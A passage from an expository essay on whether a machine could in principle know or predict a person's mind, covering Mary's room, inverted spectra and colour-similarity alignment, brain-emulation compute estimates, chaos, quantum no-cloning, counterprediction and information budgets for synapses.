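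If knowing what red is like just means being in a state like B, RoboMary succeeds, and Tye is wrong that the experience has to come first. But people who find Jackson's argument convincing will deny that B is enough. *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005) argues that the disagreement depends on whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in, a question the robot example doesn't help to settle.

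If Dennett is right, the machine would have to put itself into a state like Maria's to know what her experience is like. RoboMary calculates what state B is, but she doesn't know what red is like until she puts herself into it. She can do this because she is built like the robots she studies, and a machine built very differently from Maria may have no state that corresponds to hers. If the machine ran a copy of Maria, the copy would be in the right state, and Dennett would presumably say that it knows how tea tastes. It is less clear that the machine would know, though it might if it could use the copy's state as its own, as RoboMary does when she lets her model take over from her locked colour system.

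### What follows from a physical description?

Chalmers puts the question more generally in *Constructing the World*, arguing that a perfect reasoner could work out everything that is true from a fairly small set of basic truths. The 2013 review *David Chalmers, Constructing the World* notes that the book begins with Laplace, whose imagined intelligence needed only physical facts.

Chalmers gives his ideal reasoner more than that. He calls the starting information PQTI. In *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, P stands for the physical truths, Q for the truths about what it is like to be each conscious subject, and I for truths involving words like "I" and "now". T is the claim that there is nothing else. Without it, the reasoner couldn't rule out a ghost in Maria's café that leaves everything else unchanged. The reasoner needs I because even with a complete description of herself and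 her double in the other city, Maria couldn't tell which of them she is.

Chalmers includes Q because he thinks truths about experience can't be deduced from physical truths. If he is right, a machine given only the physical truths, P, could reason perfectly forever without finding out how the tea tastes. His book also describes an imaginary virtual-reality device, the cosmoscope, which conveys P, Q and I to its user. Presumably it would convey the taste of tea by making the user taste it, so it would help only a machine that could have experiences.

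Physicalists disagree about this. Those who say Mary learns an old fact in a new form can accept that Q doesn't follow from P by reasoning alone. But *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, also by Chalmers, describes a stronger view that he calls type-A materialism, on which there is no further question about a system's consciousness once we know what functions it performs. Dennett holds a view of this kind, which implies that the machine's description already contains everything there is to know about Maria's tea.

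Jackson later became a physicalist. *Postscript on Qualia* compares colour experience to motion. If we know where a bus was at every moment, we can deduce that it moved, provided that motion in our world is just being in different places at different times. He came to think that "the redness of our reds" can be deduced in the same way from enough physical information. By 2003, he argued that an experience of red represents something as being red, and that we mistake this for a special property of the experience itself. The experience needn't have the property it represents, just as a thought about a dragon doesn't contain any fire. On this view, Mary's new state represents things in a way that her old states didn't, but she has not discovered a new kind of fact.

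There is also a strong argument against non-physical facts about experience. When Mary steps outside and says "so that's what red looks like", physical events in her brain seem enough to explain every movement of her mouth. If what she learned were a non-physical fact, she would apparently have said the same words without learning it. But nobody has deduced the look of a colour or the taste of a drink from a physical description. Jackson's later view depends on general reasons for believing physicalism and on his theory of what experiences are, so it supports the claim that the deduction is possible but doesn't show how to do it.

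### Could your red be my green?

Nagel ended his paper by suggesting that people might learn to describe at least some features of experience in terms that any creature could understand. He thought the structure of perception was the most promising place to start. For example, someone blind from birth can understand that orange is more like red than like blue.

The inverted spectrum is an old problem about how much this structure reveals. Suppose Maria's sister has always experienced each hue as Maria experiences the opposite one, so ripe tomatoes look to her the way limes look to Maria. She learned to call tomatoes "red" like everyone else. If the sisters also agree about which colours are similar, no question about colours would reveal the difference.

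But human colour vision is not symmetrical enough for this swap. People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, for example, and a dark yellow looks brown while a dark blue still looks blue. Maria's sister would therefore give different answers about some colours. This suggests that a colour's similarities to other colours might be enough to identify it. *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* describes a similar theory, quality-space theory, which places each mental quality in a space based on which things a person can tell apart.

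*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that compares colour similarity structures without being told which colour is which. Suppose one group of people rates red and orange as 1 apart, orange and blue as 4 apart, and red and blue as 5 apart. A second group rates the same three colours, but the analyst sees only code letters. X and Y are 5 apart, X and Z are 4 apart, and Y and Z are 1 apart. The only pairing that preserves all the distances makes X blue, Y red and Z orange. If all three colours were 4 apart in both groups, every pairing would fit equally well, and the method could not detect an inversion.

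With more colours and noisy ratings, no pairing fits perfectly, so the method looks for the matching that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² × Tᵢₖ × Tⱼₗ.

Here Dᵢⱼ is how much colours i and j differ for the first group, D′ₖₗ is how much colours k and l differ for the second, and Tᵢₖ is the weight given to matching i with k. The sum covers every combination of i, j, k and l. The researchers use the labels only afterwards, to count how many colours the method matched correctly.

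Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, which make 4,278 pairs. In a companion study, *Is my "red" your "red"?*, they found that the method could correctly align groups of people with typical colour vision. It failed to align people with typical vision and people with atypical vision, such as red-green colour blindness. Between those groups, it matched only 7 of the 93 colours (7.53%) correctly, while random pairing would get one right on average.

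A more conventional comparison would have missed much of this difference. When the researchers used the colour labels from the start and compared the two groups' ratings for the same pairs of colours, such as red and green, the correlation was fairly high, at 0.57. The ratings followed the same broad pattern but differed in the details that identify individual colours. Kawakita and colleagues think the structural difference caused by red-green colour blindness probably explains why the alignment failed.

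A successful match is good evidence against a simple swap of colours between groups. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because each group's ratings combine those of many people. Even with a match, Maria's sister could still have an entirely different set of colour qualities, related to one another exactly as Maria's are. Some supporters of quality-space theory would say that this is no difference at all, because a quality is nothing more than its relations to other qualities. They may be right, but the ratings can't show it, because they would be the same either way.

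A match also doesn't show that there is any experience behind the ratings. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 rate the same colours from text, and its ratings aligned well with those of people with typical vision. The ratings of people with atypical vision matched GPT-4's for only one colour out of 93, although the correlation was 0.67. GPT-4 probably learned from text how people relate colours to each other, and few people would conclude from these results that seeing red is more familiar to it than to someone who is colour-blind.

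### Loops that make no difference outside

A theory of consciousness might help the machine identify which physical systems have experiences. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another, and recurrent processing theory ties it to feedback in the brain. Both imply that a network without loops is not conscious.

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an objection called the unfolding argument. Suppose a single unit turns on when it gets a signal and then keeps itself on through a loop. After three moments, it is on if a signal arrived at any of them. Three units in a row can do the same job without a loop. The first turns on if there is a signal at the first moment, and each later unit turns on if there is a signal at its own moment or the unit before it is on. The last unit ends in the same state as the looped unit for all eight possible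 sequences of signals. We can replace any network with loops in this way for a limited time, using one copy of the network for each moment. Unfolding a brain for an hour in steps of a millisecond would take 3.6 million copies.

Some theories say that only the version with loops is conscious. Researchers normally test such a theory by comparing what it predicts about someone's experience with what the person says or does. But the two versions say and do the same things. If we trust their reports, the theory is wrong about the unfolded version, which also reports experiences. If we don't, we can't test the theory this way. Doerig and colleagues concluded that such theories are either false or outside science.

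Researchers can look inside a network to find out which one they have. Recording one interior unit was enough to distinguish He and colleagues' loop from their chain. But a recording doesn't show which network has experiences, and to establish that, the researchers would apparently need reports again.

Supporters of these theories answer that we needn't treat every possible system as equally uncertain. Each of us knows from our own case that at least one brain with loops is conscious, and researchers can compare different states of such brains. According to *Illuminating consciousness*, recent evidence suggests that a measure of irreducible information from brain imaging rises and falls with arousal, from coma to waking. This is useful evidence about human brains, but it doesn't test the theory's claim about an unfolded one.

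Tsuchiya and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the argument relies on a kind of behaviourism. *When philosophical nuance matters* makes a related point about functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's states do. Doerig and colleagues favour this view but seem to describe function at a coarse level. Both theories they criticise allow a system made of other materials to be conscious if it has the right abstract organisation. A functionalist could therefore count the loops as part of the function.

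*Time consciousness* questions how the argument treats time. The original and unfolded networks match in that each gets an input at one moment and gives an output at a later one. If experience depends on a continuous process between those moments, matching inputs and outputs may leave out something important. Researchers could investigate this difference too, but they would still have to show that it matters for experience.

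Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, suggest asking which features of a system go with which experiences, while setting aside what consciousness is. They distinguish five levels at which the relevant features might lie, including behaviour, computation and causal structure. Applied to current language models, their method gave probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which level they treated as important and how they read the evidence. They warn that these figures show the effect of different assumptions and are not empirical estimates.

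Whether the machine's copy of Maria would taste the tea also depends on the choice of level. If experience depends only on behaviour or computation, an accurate copy would taste it. Supporters of integrated information theory would say that a copy running on an ordinary computer has almost no experience, because the computer's physical parts don't affect one another in the way neurons do. Under either view, the copy would praise the tea in exactly Maria's words, so the waiter couldn't learn which view is right by asking it.

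## Do physics and logic set limits on the machine?

The example of the waiter assumed that the laws of nature allow a copy of Maria. Some arguments suggest that they don't. Others suggest that even a machine with a perfect copy couldn't forecast what she will do, though it might still know everything about what is inside her now.

### How large a computer?

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap to brain emulation for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. For the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible, AI Impacts (2015) lists their estimates of the computing power needed as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations per second. Published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second.

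Much of this spread probably comes from disagreement about how much detail a simulation needs. The roadmap includes figures that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich compiled for how many operations it takes to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. The last column scales these figures up to one second of activity in a round 10¹¹ neurons, leaving out the operations needed to simulate synapses.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per millisecond | Whole brain, per second |
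|---|---|---|
| Adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich's simplified model | 13 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, which follows the flow of ions | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, with each neuron split into 10,000 parts | 12 million | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

More detail in a model isn't always worth the extra computation. Izhikevich's neuron model can produce about as many of the firing patterns of real neurons as the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model, with about a hundredth of the computation.

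*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as a brain does, which may be much less than copying a brain would require. Carlsmith considered estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

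One of Carlsmith's methods starts from the brain's energy use. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the brain's computing involves erasing bits, and a computer needs no more than one operation for each, then about 7 × 10²¹ operations a second would be enough to match it. Carlsmith didn't consider the argument conclusive. An emulation could still need more, because it might have to calculate the movements of molecules, which the brain doesn't have to compute.

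Fugaku, a supercomputer that Carlsmith used for comparison, could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2020. El Capitan, which became the world's fastest in late 2024, does about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. AI data centres do more, though with less precise arithmetic. One Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them do about 10²⁰, and the largest data centres of 2026 have several times that capacity. A hundred thousand H100s would be more than enough for Carlsmith's range and for Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest level, but would fall short of the middle level by a factor of 100 and of the highest by a factor of 100,000.

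Simulating a particular person's brain requires memory as well as speed. In 2005, Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, on 27 ordinary processors. Each second of activity took 50 days to simulate. He couldn't store the connections, which according to Carlsmith would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so the program generated them again each time it needed them. The network did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

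A machine with too little capacity might be unable to represent Maria's brain or to make forecasts that depend on its details. But this is a practical limit on resources, which "in principle" sets aside. None of these estimates suggests that a law of nature rules out a machine with enough capacity.

### Errors that grow

Heninger and Johnson argued in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos limits what any intelligence could forecast, however much computing power it has. They wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

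In a chaotic system, such as the fish model from earlier, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and grows tenfold each second, it is e × 10ᵗ after t seconds. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches size L, it lasts log₁₀(L/e) seconds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only log₁₀(1,000) = 3 seconds, and a million times more precisely adds six.

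In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) describes a more extreme example from the physicist Michael Berry. The gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the molecules in a box of gas unpredictable after about fifty collisions, and no machine could track every such electron.

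AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews good evidence for chaos in small groups of neurons. In one experiment on connected neurons from a guinea pig's brainstem, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Ten doublings multiply uncertainty by about a thousand, so a thousandfold gain in precision would extend a forecast of these cells by at most a tenth of a second. In a human brain during an epileptic seizure, uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and the same gain would extend a forecast by 3 to 5 seconds.

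Nervous systems also move in and out of chaos. When researchers flashed a light at the eyes of salamanders and people fewer than 9 times per second, the retina responded the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes per second, its response repeated only every second flash, and above 12, only every fourth. Above 15, it became chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically, but they settle into a regular pattern when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned.

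It is less clear whether the healthy human brain as a whole is chaotic. Researchers disagree about how to interpret scalp recordings, because some kinds of noise look much like chaos. A disturbance among Maria's molecules would change her order only if it grew through every level, from molecules to neurons to networks to behaviour. If disturbances average out at one of these levels, the growth stops there. This happens in a computer chip, where a slight change in voltage doesn't turn a 0 into a 1. Heninger and Johnson say the question is partly unsolved, but they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable.

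Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the brains of twenty people over 3 to 12 days. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what the people were doing, with rapid chaotic bursts when their behaviour changed. If that pattern is general, it might be easy for a machine to predict that Maria will keep reading her newspaper but hard to predict when she'll put it down.

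Chaos limits detailed forecasts, but it needn't stop the machine from giving good probabilities. People can't predict the weather on a particular day next month, but they know roughly how often it rains at that time of year. Heninger and Johnson warn that even probabilistic forecasts can fail in systems whose probabilities change unpredictably.

Chaos doesn't hide what is in Maria's mind now. Her belief about coffee has lasted through years of fluctuating brain activity, so it can't depend on the exact state of every neuron at one moment. Chaos can also help to reveal a system's past. Suppose a computer doubles a hidden number between 0 and 1 every second, keeping only the part after the decimal point. An observer sees only whether each result is at least a half. Each observation reveals one more binary digit of the original number, though it doesn't help her predict the next observation.

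Heninger and Johnson also argue that chaos makes brain emulation much harder, because a simplified model of a chaotic neuron may not be good enough. This is a serious problem if the copy has to follow Maria's brain from moment to moment. If the copy only has to behave as she might have behaved, it needs the right probabilities, which should usually be easier to get. But leaving the chaos out could make the probabilities wrong. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational study that suggests brains may use chaos to calculate probabilities.

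Some readers on LessWrong thought the argument from chaos missed the point. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* said that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can control it, so they don't need to forecast its chaotic motion. Another, replying to *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, said that the ball's unpredictability doesn't prove there is a limit to a player's skill. They may be right about skill, but the waiter could make Maria's order more predictable by telling her that the coffee machine is broken, without learning anything about her mind.

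### States that nobody can copy

A machine could extend its forecasts a little by measuring more precisely, unless physics prevents it. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asked whether quantum mechanics prevents such measurements of brains. He started from the no-cloning theorem, under which no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state.

The simplest quantum system is a qubit, whose state is written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. If α and β are real numbers, measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability α² and 1 with probability β². The measurement reveals only the 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information about α and β.

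Suppose a machine can copy any qubit that is definitely 0 or definitely 1. Quantum processes are linear, so the machine's output for a combination of the two states must be the same combination of its outputs for each. Given α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, it must produce α|00⟩ + β|11⟩, a pair of qubits that always give the same result when measured. If α² and β² are both a half, two true copies would give different results half the time, so the machine has failed to copy the qubit. Anyone who already knows how to prepare a state can still make more qubits in that state.

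Aaronson didn't think ordinary quantum randomness sets an interesting limit on prediction. If Maria let a radioactive atom decide between tea and coffee, a machine that knew the atom's state could calculate the exact probability of each. A Predictor only has to give the right probabilities, so this machine would succeed. He was interested in cases where nobody could calculate the probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

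He called a qubit with this kind of uncertainty a freebit. It would have to come from the early universe, and its state couldn't depend on anything a machine could have measured along the way. Light from a laser wouldn't qualify, because the machine could work out the probabilities by studying the laser. One possible source is the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Aaronson pointed out the strange consequence that someone deep in a mine, shielded from this radiation, might become predictable until she came out.

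For freebits to matter, they must also affect people's choices. Aaronson imagined a single photon that slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near a channel in a neuron's wall. The channel opens, the neuron fires, other neurons follow, and the person makes a different decision. He said we need to know whether this would take seconds, hours or days. The photon must also have no other large effects, because a machine could use those to learn about it without touching the brain. Aaronson remained sceptical of his own picture and claimed only that it makes sense and that future research could refute it.

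A common objection is that brains are too warm and noisy for delicate quantum states. In 2000, physicist Max Tegmark estimated that such states in the brain would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. In a review, AI Impacts reported that the robin's magnetic sense seems to be an exception, depending on quantum states that last at least 100 microseconds, but found no evidence of anything similar in the human brain.

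This is a strong objection to theories that treat the brain as a quantum computer, but a weaker one to Aaronson's picture. A freebit doesn't need to survive for long inside Maria's head if it can change the outcome of a single event when it arrives. However, heat constantly jostles the same molecules, and nobody has shown that freebits have any additional effect. People are also fairly predictable even when they try not to be. Aaronson wrote a crude program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was often right about 70% of the time.

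The no-cloning theorem limits what a machine can know about Maria's present state, because the machine couldn't copy every unknown quantum state in her brain. But the strength of a synapse depends on many molecules, and the machine could measure it without knowing the exact quantum state of any of them. The machine could measure her wiring the same way, and probably whatever stores her beliefs. If freebits exist and affect some of her choices, they would also limit forecasts, but only of those choices.

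### Telling Maria the forecast

Suppose the machine shows Maria its prediction of whether she will order tea or coffee, and she has decided to order the other one. Whichever drink it predicts, the prediction will be wrong, and more speed or data would not help.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that does the same thing. It has a red light and a green light, and when given a forecast of which one it will flash, it flashes the other. Such a box would be easy to build and could follow deterministic laws. So Maria doesn't need free will or randomness in her brain to defeat the machine.

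The limit applies only to a forecast that reaches Maria before she acts. It hides nothing about her from the machine, which can know her rule perfectly. If the machine's forecast is sealed in an envelope, it no longer affects her order and can be correct. If she hears a forecast of tea, a second machine that also receives that forecast can correctly predict that she'll order coffee.

Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, argued in 1960 that a similar problem arises even for people who aren't contrary. Suppose a scientist has a complete and accurate description of Maria's brain. If she reads and believes it, her brain changes, so the description is out of date. The scientist could write a version that would become accurate if she believed it, but it would be inaccurate if she didn't, so she wouldn't be wrong to reject it. The argument applies to her present structure as well as her future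 choices, but it limits only what she can be told, because the scientist can still have an accurate description and keep it to himself.

In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that hiding the forecast isn't always enough. If Maria has the same data and computing power as the machine, she can work out its forecast and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both Maria and the machine would have time to finish. Suppose the machine computes for T minutes and Maria for S minutes. To forecast her choice, the machine has to work through her calculation and then add a step, so T must be greater than S. But to reproduce the machine's calculation, Maria needs S to be at least T. Both conditions can't hold at once. Either could succeed if the other stopped early, so Scriven's argument doesn't show that Maria is unpredictable to a machine with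 enough of a head start.

Laplace's intelligence would apparently have no such difficulty, but Ismael argues that no part of the universe could know enough to play that role. To be certain what will happen in the café in 24 hours, a machine would need to know about everything within a light-day, or about 26 billion kilometres, because anything within that distance could affect the café in time. But a signal from the edge of that region takes the whole day to reach the café, so the machine can't have all the information in advance. Ismael also says that, in relativity, these distant events are no more settled from where we stand than the future is. That claim is more controversial, and the machine's problem doesn't depend on it. In practice, though, nothing billions of kilometres away is likely to change what Maria drinks.

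A forecast that Maria hears can still be right if she is less stubborn. Suppose that when the machine announces a probability p that she'll order tea, her actual probability becomes 0.9 − 0.5p. If it announces 0.9, her actual probability is 0.45. But if it solves p = 0.9 − 0.5p and announces 0.6, her actual probability is also 0.6. An accurate announcement always exists if her probability changes smoothly with the forecast. None exists for the contrary Maria because her response jumps from certain tea to certain coffee. A forecast can also make itself true, for example if the waiter hears that Maria will want tea and pours it before she can speak.

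### Two machines that predict each other

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved a more general limit that would hold under any laws of physics. It doesn't rely on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it covers observation and memory as well as prediction. He considered devices that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions. In his sense, a device can infer something if, for every yes-or-no question about that thing, there is a set-up that guarantees a correct answer.

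No device can infer its own answers, because it can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" Two devices, A and B, also can't both infer each other's answers if we can set up each one in any way, regardless of how we set up the other. If A can infer B's answer, some set-up of A correctly answers "Is B's answer yes?", which makes A's answer the same as B's. If B can infer A's answer, some set-up of B correctly answers "Is A's answer no?", which makes B's answer the opposite of A's. If we use both set-ups at once, the answers have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

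The theorem therefore allows a machine that can infer everything Maria will say, as long as she can't do the same to the machine. It rules out only guaranteed success on every question, so two machines could still predict each other correctly 99% of the time. Wolpert also showed that a universe can't contain more than one "strong inference device", though his result doesn't rule out one. Such a device is roughly the equivalent of a universal computer, which can run any other computer's program.

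Because the theorem covers observation, it can rule out knowledge of the present as well as forecasts. But this argument applies only to questions that depend on the devices' own answers. Whether two of Maria's neurons are connected doesn't normally depend on the machine's answer.

### Undecidable questions and missing shortcuts

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second one that runs the first to get a prediction about itself and then, like the contrary Maria, does the opposite. Rice's theorem extends the result to almost any question about what a program computes. Both results rule out a method that works for every program, so they don't show that no machine could predict a particular mind, even if a mind is something like a program.

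However, these theorems are about methods that have to work for every possible program. *The Structure of Opacity* acknowledges that they don't imply that any particular program is unpredictable. A machine that only has to predict Maria doesn't need a method that also works for every other mind and computer.

The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A deterministic system with N possible states and no changing inputs must return to an earlier state within N steps, and then it repeats itself forever. For example, if someone presses only button A on Moore's four-state box, it goes from state 1 to 4 to 2 and back to 1, so we know everything it will do as long as only A is pressed. Physicists generally think that any system of limited size and energy, including a brain, has a finite number of distinguishable states. Even if each of Maria's 86 billion neurons could only be on or off, there would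 be 2⁸⁶,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ combinations. That is too many for anyone to wait for a repeat, but it doesn't make her brain's behavior undecidable.

Questions about people also usually cover a limited period. It may be hard to say whether Maria will ever order coffee again, but a simulation run up to four o'clock can show whether she'll order it then.

A different worry is that some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to find out the result is to go through every step. This property, often called computational irreducibility, is not the same as chaos. The fish model is chaotic but does have a shortcut. If the density starts at sin²(θ), it will be sin²(2ⁿθ) after n weeks, so we can jump straight to week 50. The answer will probably be useless, though, because any error in θ will have grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

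A machine could still forecast a process that has no shortcut if it knew the starting state well enough and could run the steps faster than they happen. A copy of Maria's brain running a thousand times faster than she does would get through the eight hours between her breakfast and her tea in about 29 seconds. The machine would also need to know what she will see and hear during those hours. The lack of a shortcut therefore means that a forecast needs more computation, not that it is impossible, and it doesn't prevent the machine from knowing her present structure.

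It is usually hard to prove that no shortcut exists. *The Structure of Opacity* gives the example of chess, which is finite and has completely known rules. A neural network that evaluated positions without searching ahead played fast chess at grandmaster level, but it was weaker than the engine whose evaluations it was trained on. There may be a better network that nobody has found. Similarly, someone might discover a few simple rules that predict most of what Maria does. Even without such rules, a machine with an accurate copy could forecast her order by running the copy.

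## Is there enough data about any real person?

Without a working copy of Maria's brain, a machine has to learn about her from the records of a single life. Measuring one preference to a useful precision took 509 choices between tea and hot chocolate, and her brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, each with its own strength. Counting bits gives a rough idea of whether a lifetime of behaviour could determine all those strengths.

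### A budget in bits

In the game Twenty Questions, a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can single out one thing among 2²⁰, or about a million. In general, n bits of evidence can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use the game to introduce their estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One of their examples is a fast typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit. If Maria kept up this rate for 16 hours a day over 80 years, she would produce

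10 × 3,600 × 16 × 365 × 80 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or about 2 gigabytes.

The usual estimate of how much information synapses can hold comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They examined tissue from three rats' hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. In 17 cases, the same two nerve fibres met at two separate synapses, so both synapses had the same history of signals. The two were nearly the same size, typically varying by about 8% around their average. Size is a good guide to a synapse's strength, and sizes across all the synapses ranged over a factor of 60, so about 26 different sizes could be told apart. Each synapse could therefore store log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits, and 10¹⁴ synapses could hold about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is 28,000 times Maria's lifetime output.

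So if her synapses could have any combination of strengths, her behaviour could not determine which combination she has. Choosing the questions doesn't get around this limit, because the machine learns about her only from her answers. The limit is on the amount of data, since she has time to give only so many answers in one life.

### How firm are these numbers?

The rates Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits a second for pressing the right button in a laboratory to as much as 50 for recognising objects. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated only 3 to 4 bits a second for the mental control that selects what to attend to. Even at 50 bits a second, Maria's lifetime total would be about 5,600 times too small.

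A more serious problem is that the rate leaves out some of what a person does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. That makes sense for measuring a typist's speed, but a machine could use Maria's blinks as evidence about her. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes like walking could have much higher rates. Still, to match her synapses, Maria would have to give off about 280,000 bits of information about them every waking second. A video camera records more than that, but most of the information is about other things, such as her coat and the café.

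The figure for the synapses is no more certain. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* gives estimates of their number from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. The estimate of 4.7 bits is based on those 17 pairs and assumes that all 26 sizes are equally common, although small synapses outnumber large ones. It also covers only a synapse's strength. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* separately counts the choice of which neuron to connect to. If a synapse could connect to any of 10¹¹ neurons, recording which one would take another 37 bits.

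Synapses may not even be the right thing to count. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, lists evidence against the usual view that synapses store long-term memories. For example, fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid an odour still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that the machinery that reads genes might store memories instead, but much of his proposal is speculative.

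### Why a brain may need fewer bits

Zheng and Meister get a similar total for the synapses but call it a "vast overestimate" because it assumes that any combination of connections would make a viable brain. Real synapses depend on one another. In the rat tissue, the size of one synapse in a pair could be predicted almost exactly from the size of the other.

They also get a much smaller upper limit by asking how information gets into a brain. The genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, most of which are the same in everyone. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would add about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. The total is only about twice Maria's lifetime output.

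Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) gives a smaller number, around 10⁹ bits, for what an adult has learned and still remembers. He estimated it in several ways, from how fast people take in and lose long-term memories and from how much information they need for tasks that rely on memory. At 10 bits a second, Maria could recite 10⁹ bits in under five years of 16-hour days. He stressed the limits of his estimate in the title of a later paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

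| Quantity | Bits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's output over 80 years | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | Leaves out whatever doesn't affect the task |
| Strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | Treats synapses as independent |
| The human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | Treats every part as if it shaped the brain separately |
| Everything taken in over 100 years | 3 × 10¹⁰ | Leaves out anything learned without conscious perception |
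| What an adult remembers | 10⁹ | Measures memory in use, not what the brain stores physically |

The smaller numbers, which make the machine's task look possible, don't account for chance. Identical twins have the same genome, but random events during brain development give them different wiring. A machine would need information about those events to get Maria's synapses right, though perhaps not to work out what she remembers.

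Even a large enough record may also not contain the right information. If Maria never mentions her first teacher, a lifetime of café orders won't reveal the teacher's name. Working out her brain from her genes and experiences would require a detailed account of how they produce a brain, and nobody has one that is nearly detailed enough.

### Twelve thousand facts about a child

Nobody has a record of everything a person has done, but social scientists have tested how much a detailed record can predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, tested the children and visited their homes.

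The contest's 160 teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's average grade, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about a tenth. A simple model did nearly as well with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same or a similar outcome when the child was nine.

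The scores for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare because some outcomes are much rarer than others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, while 23% of carers had taken part in job training. The low scores were not due to any one method, since the teams used many different techniques and their predictions were closer to one another's than the best predictions were to the truth.

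To find out what had gone wrong, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades the best model had predicted badly. They divided the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. Learning error is how far the prediction is from the true average for those people. If ten children had identical records and very different grades, even a perfect method would have to make the same prediction for all ten.

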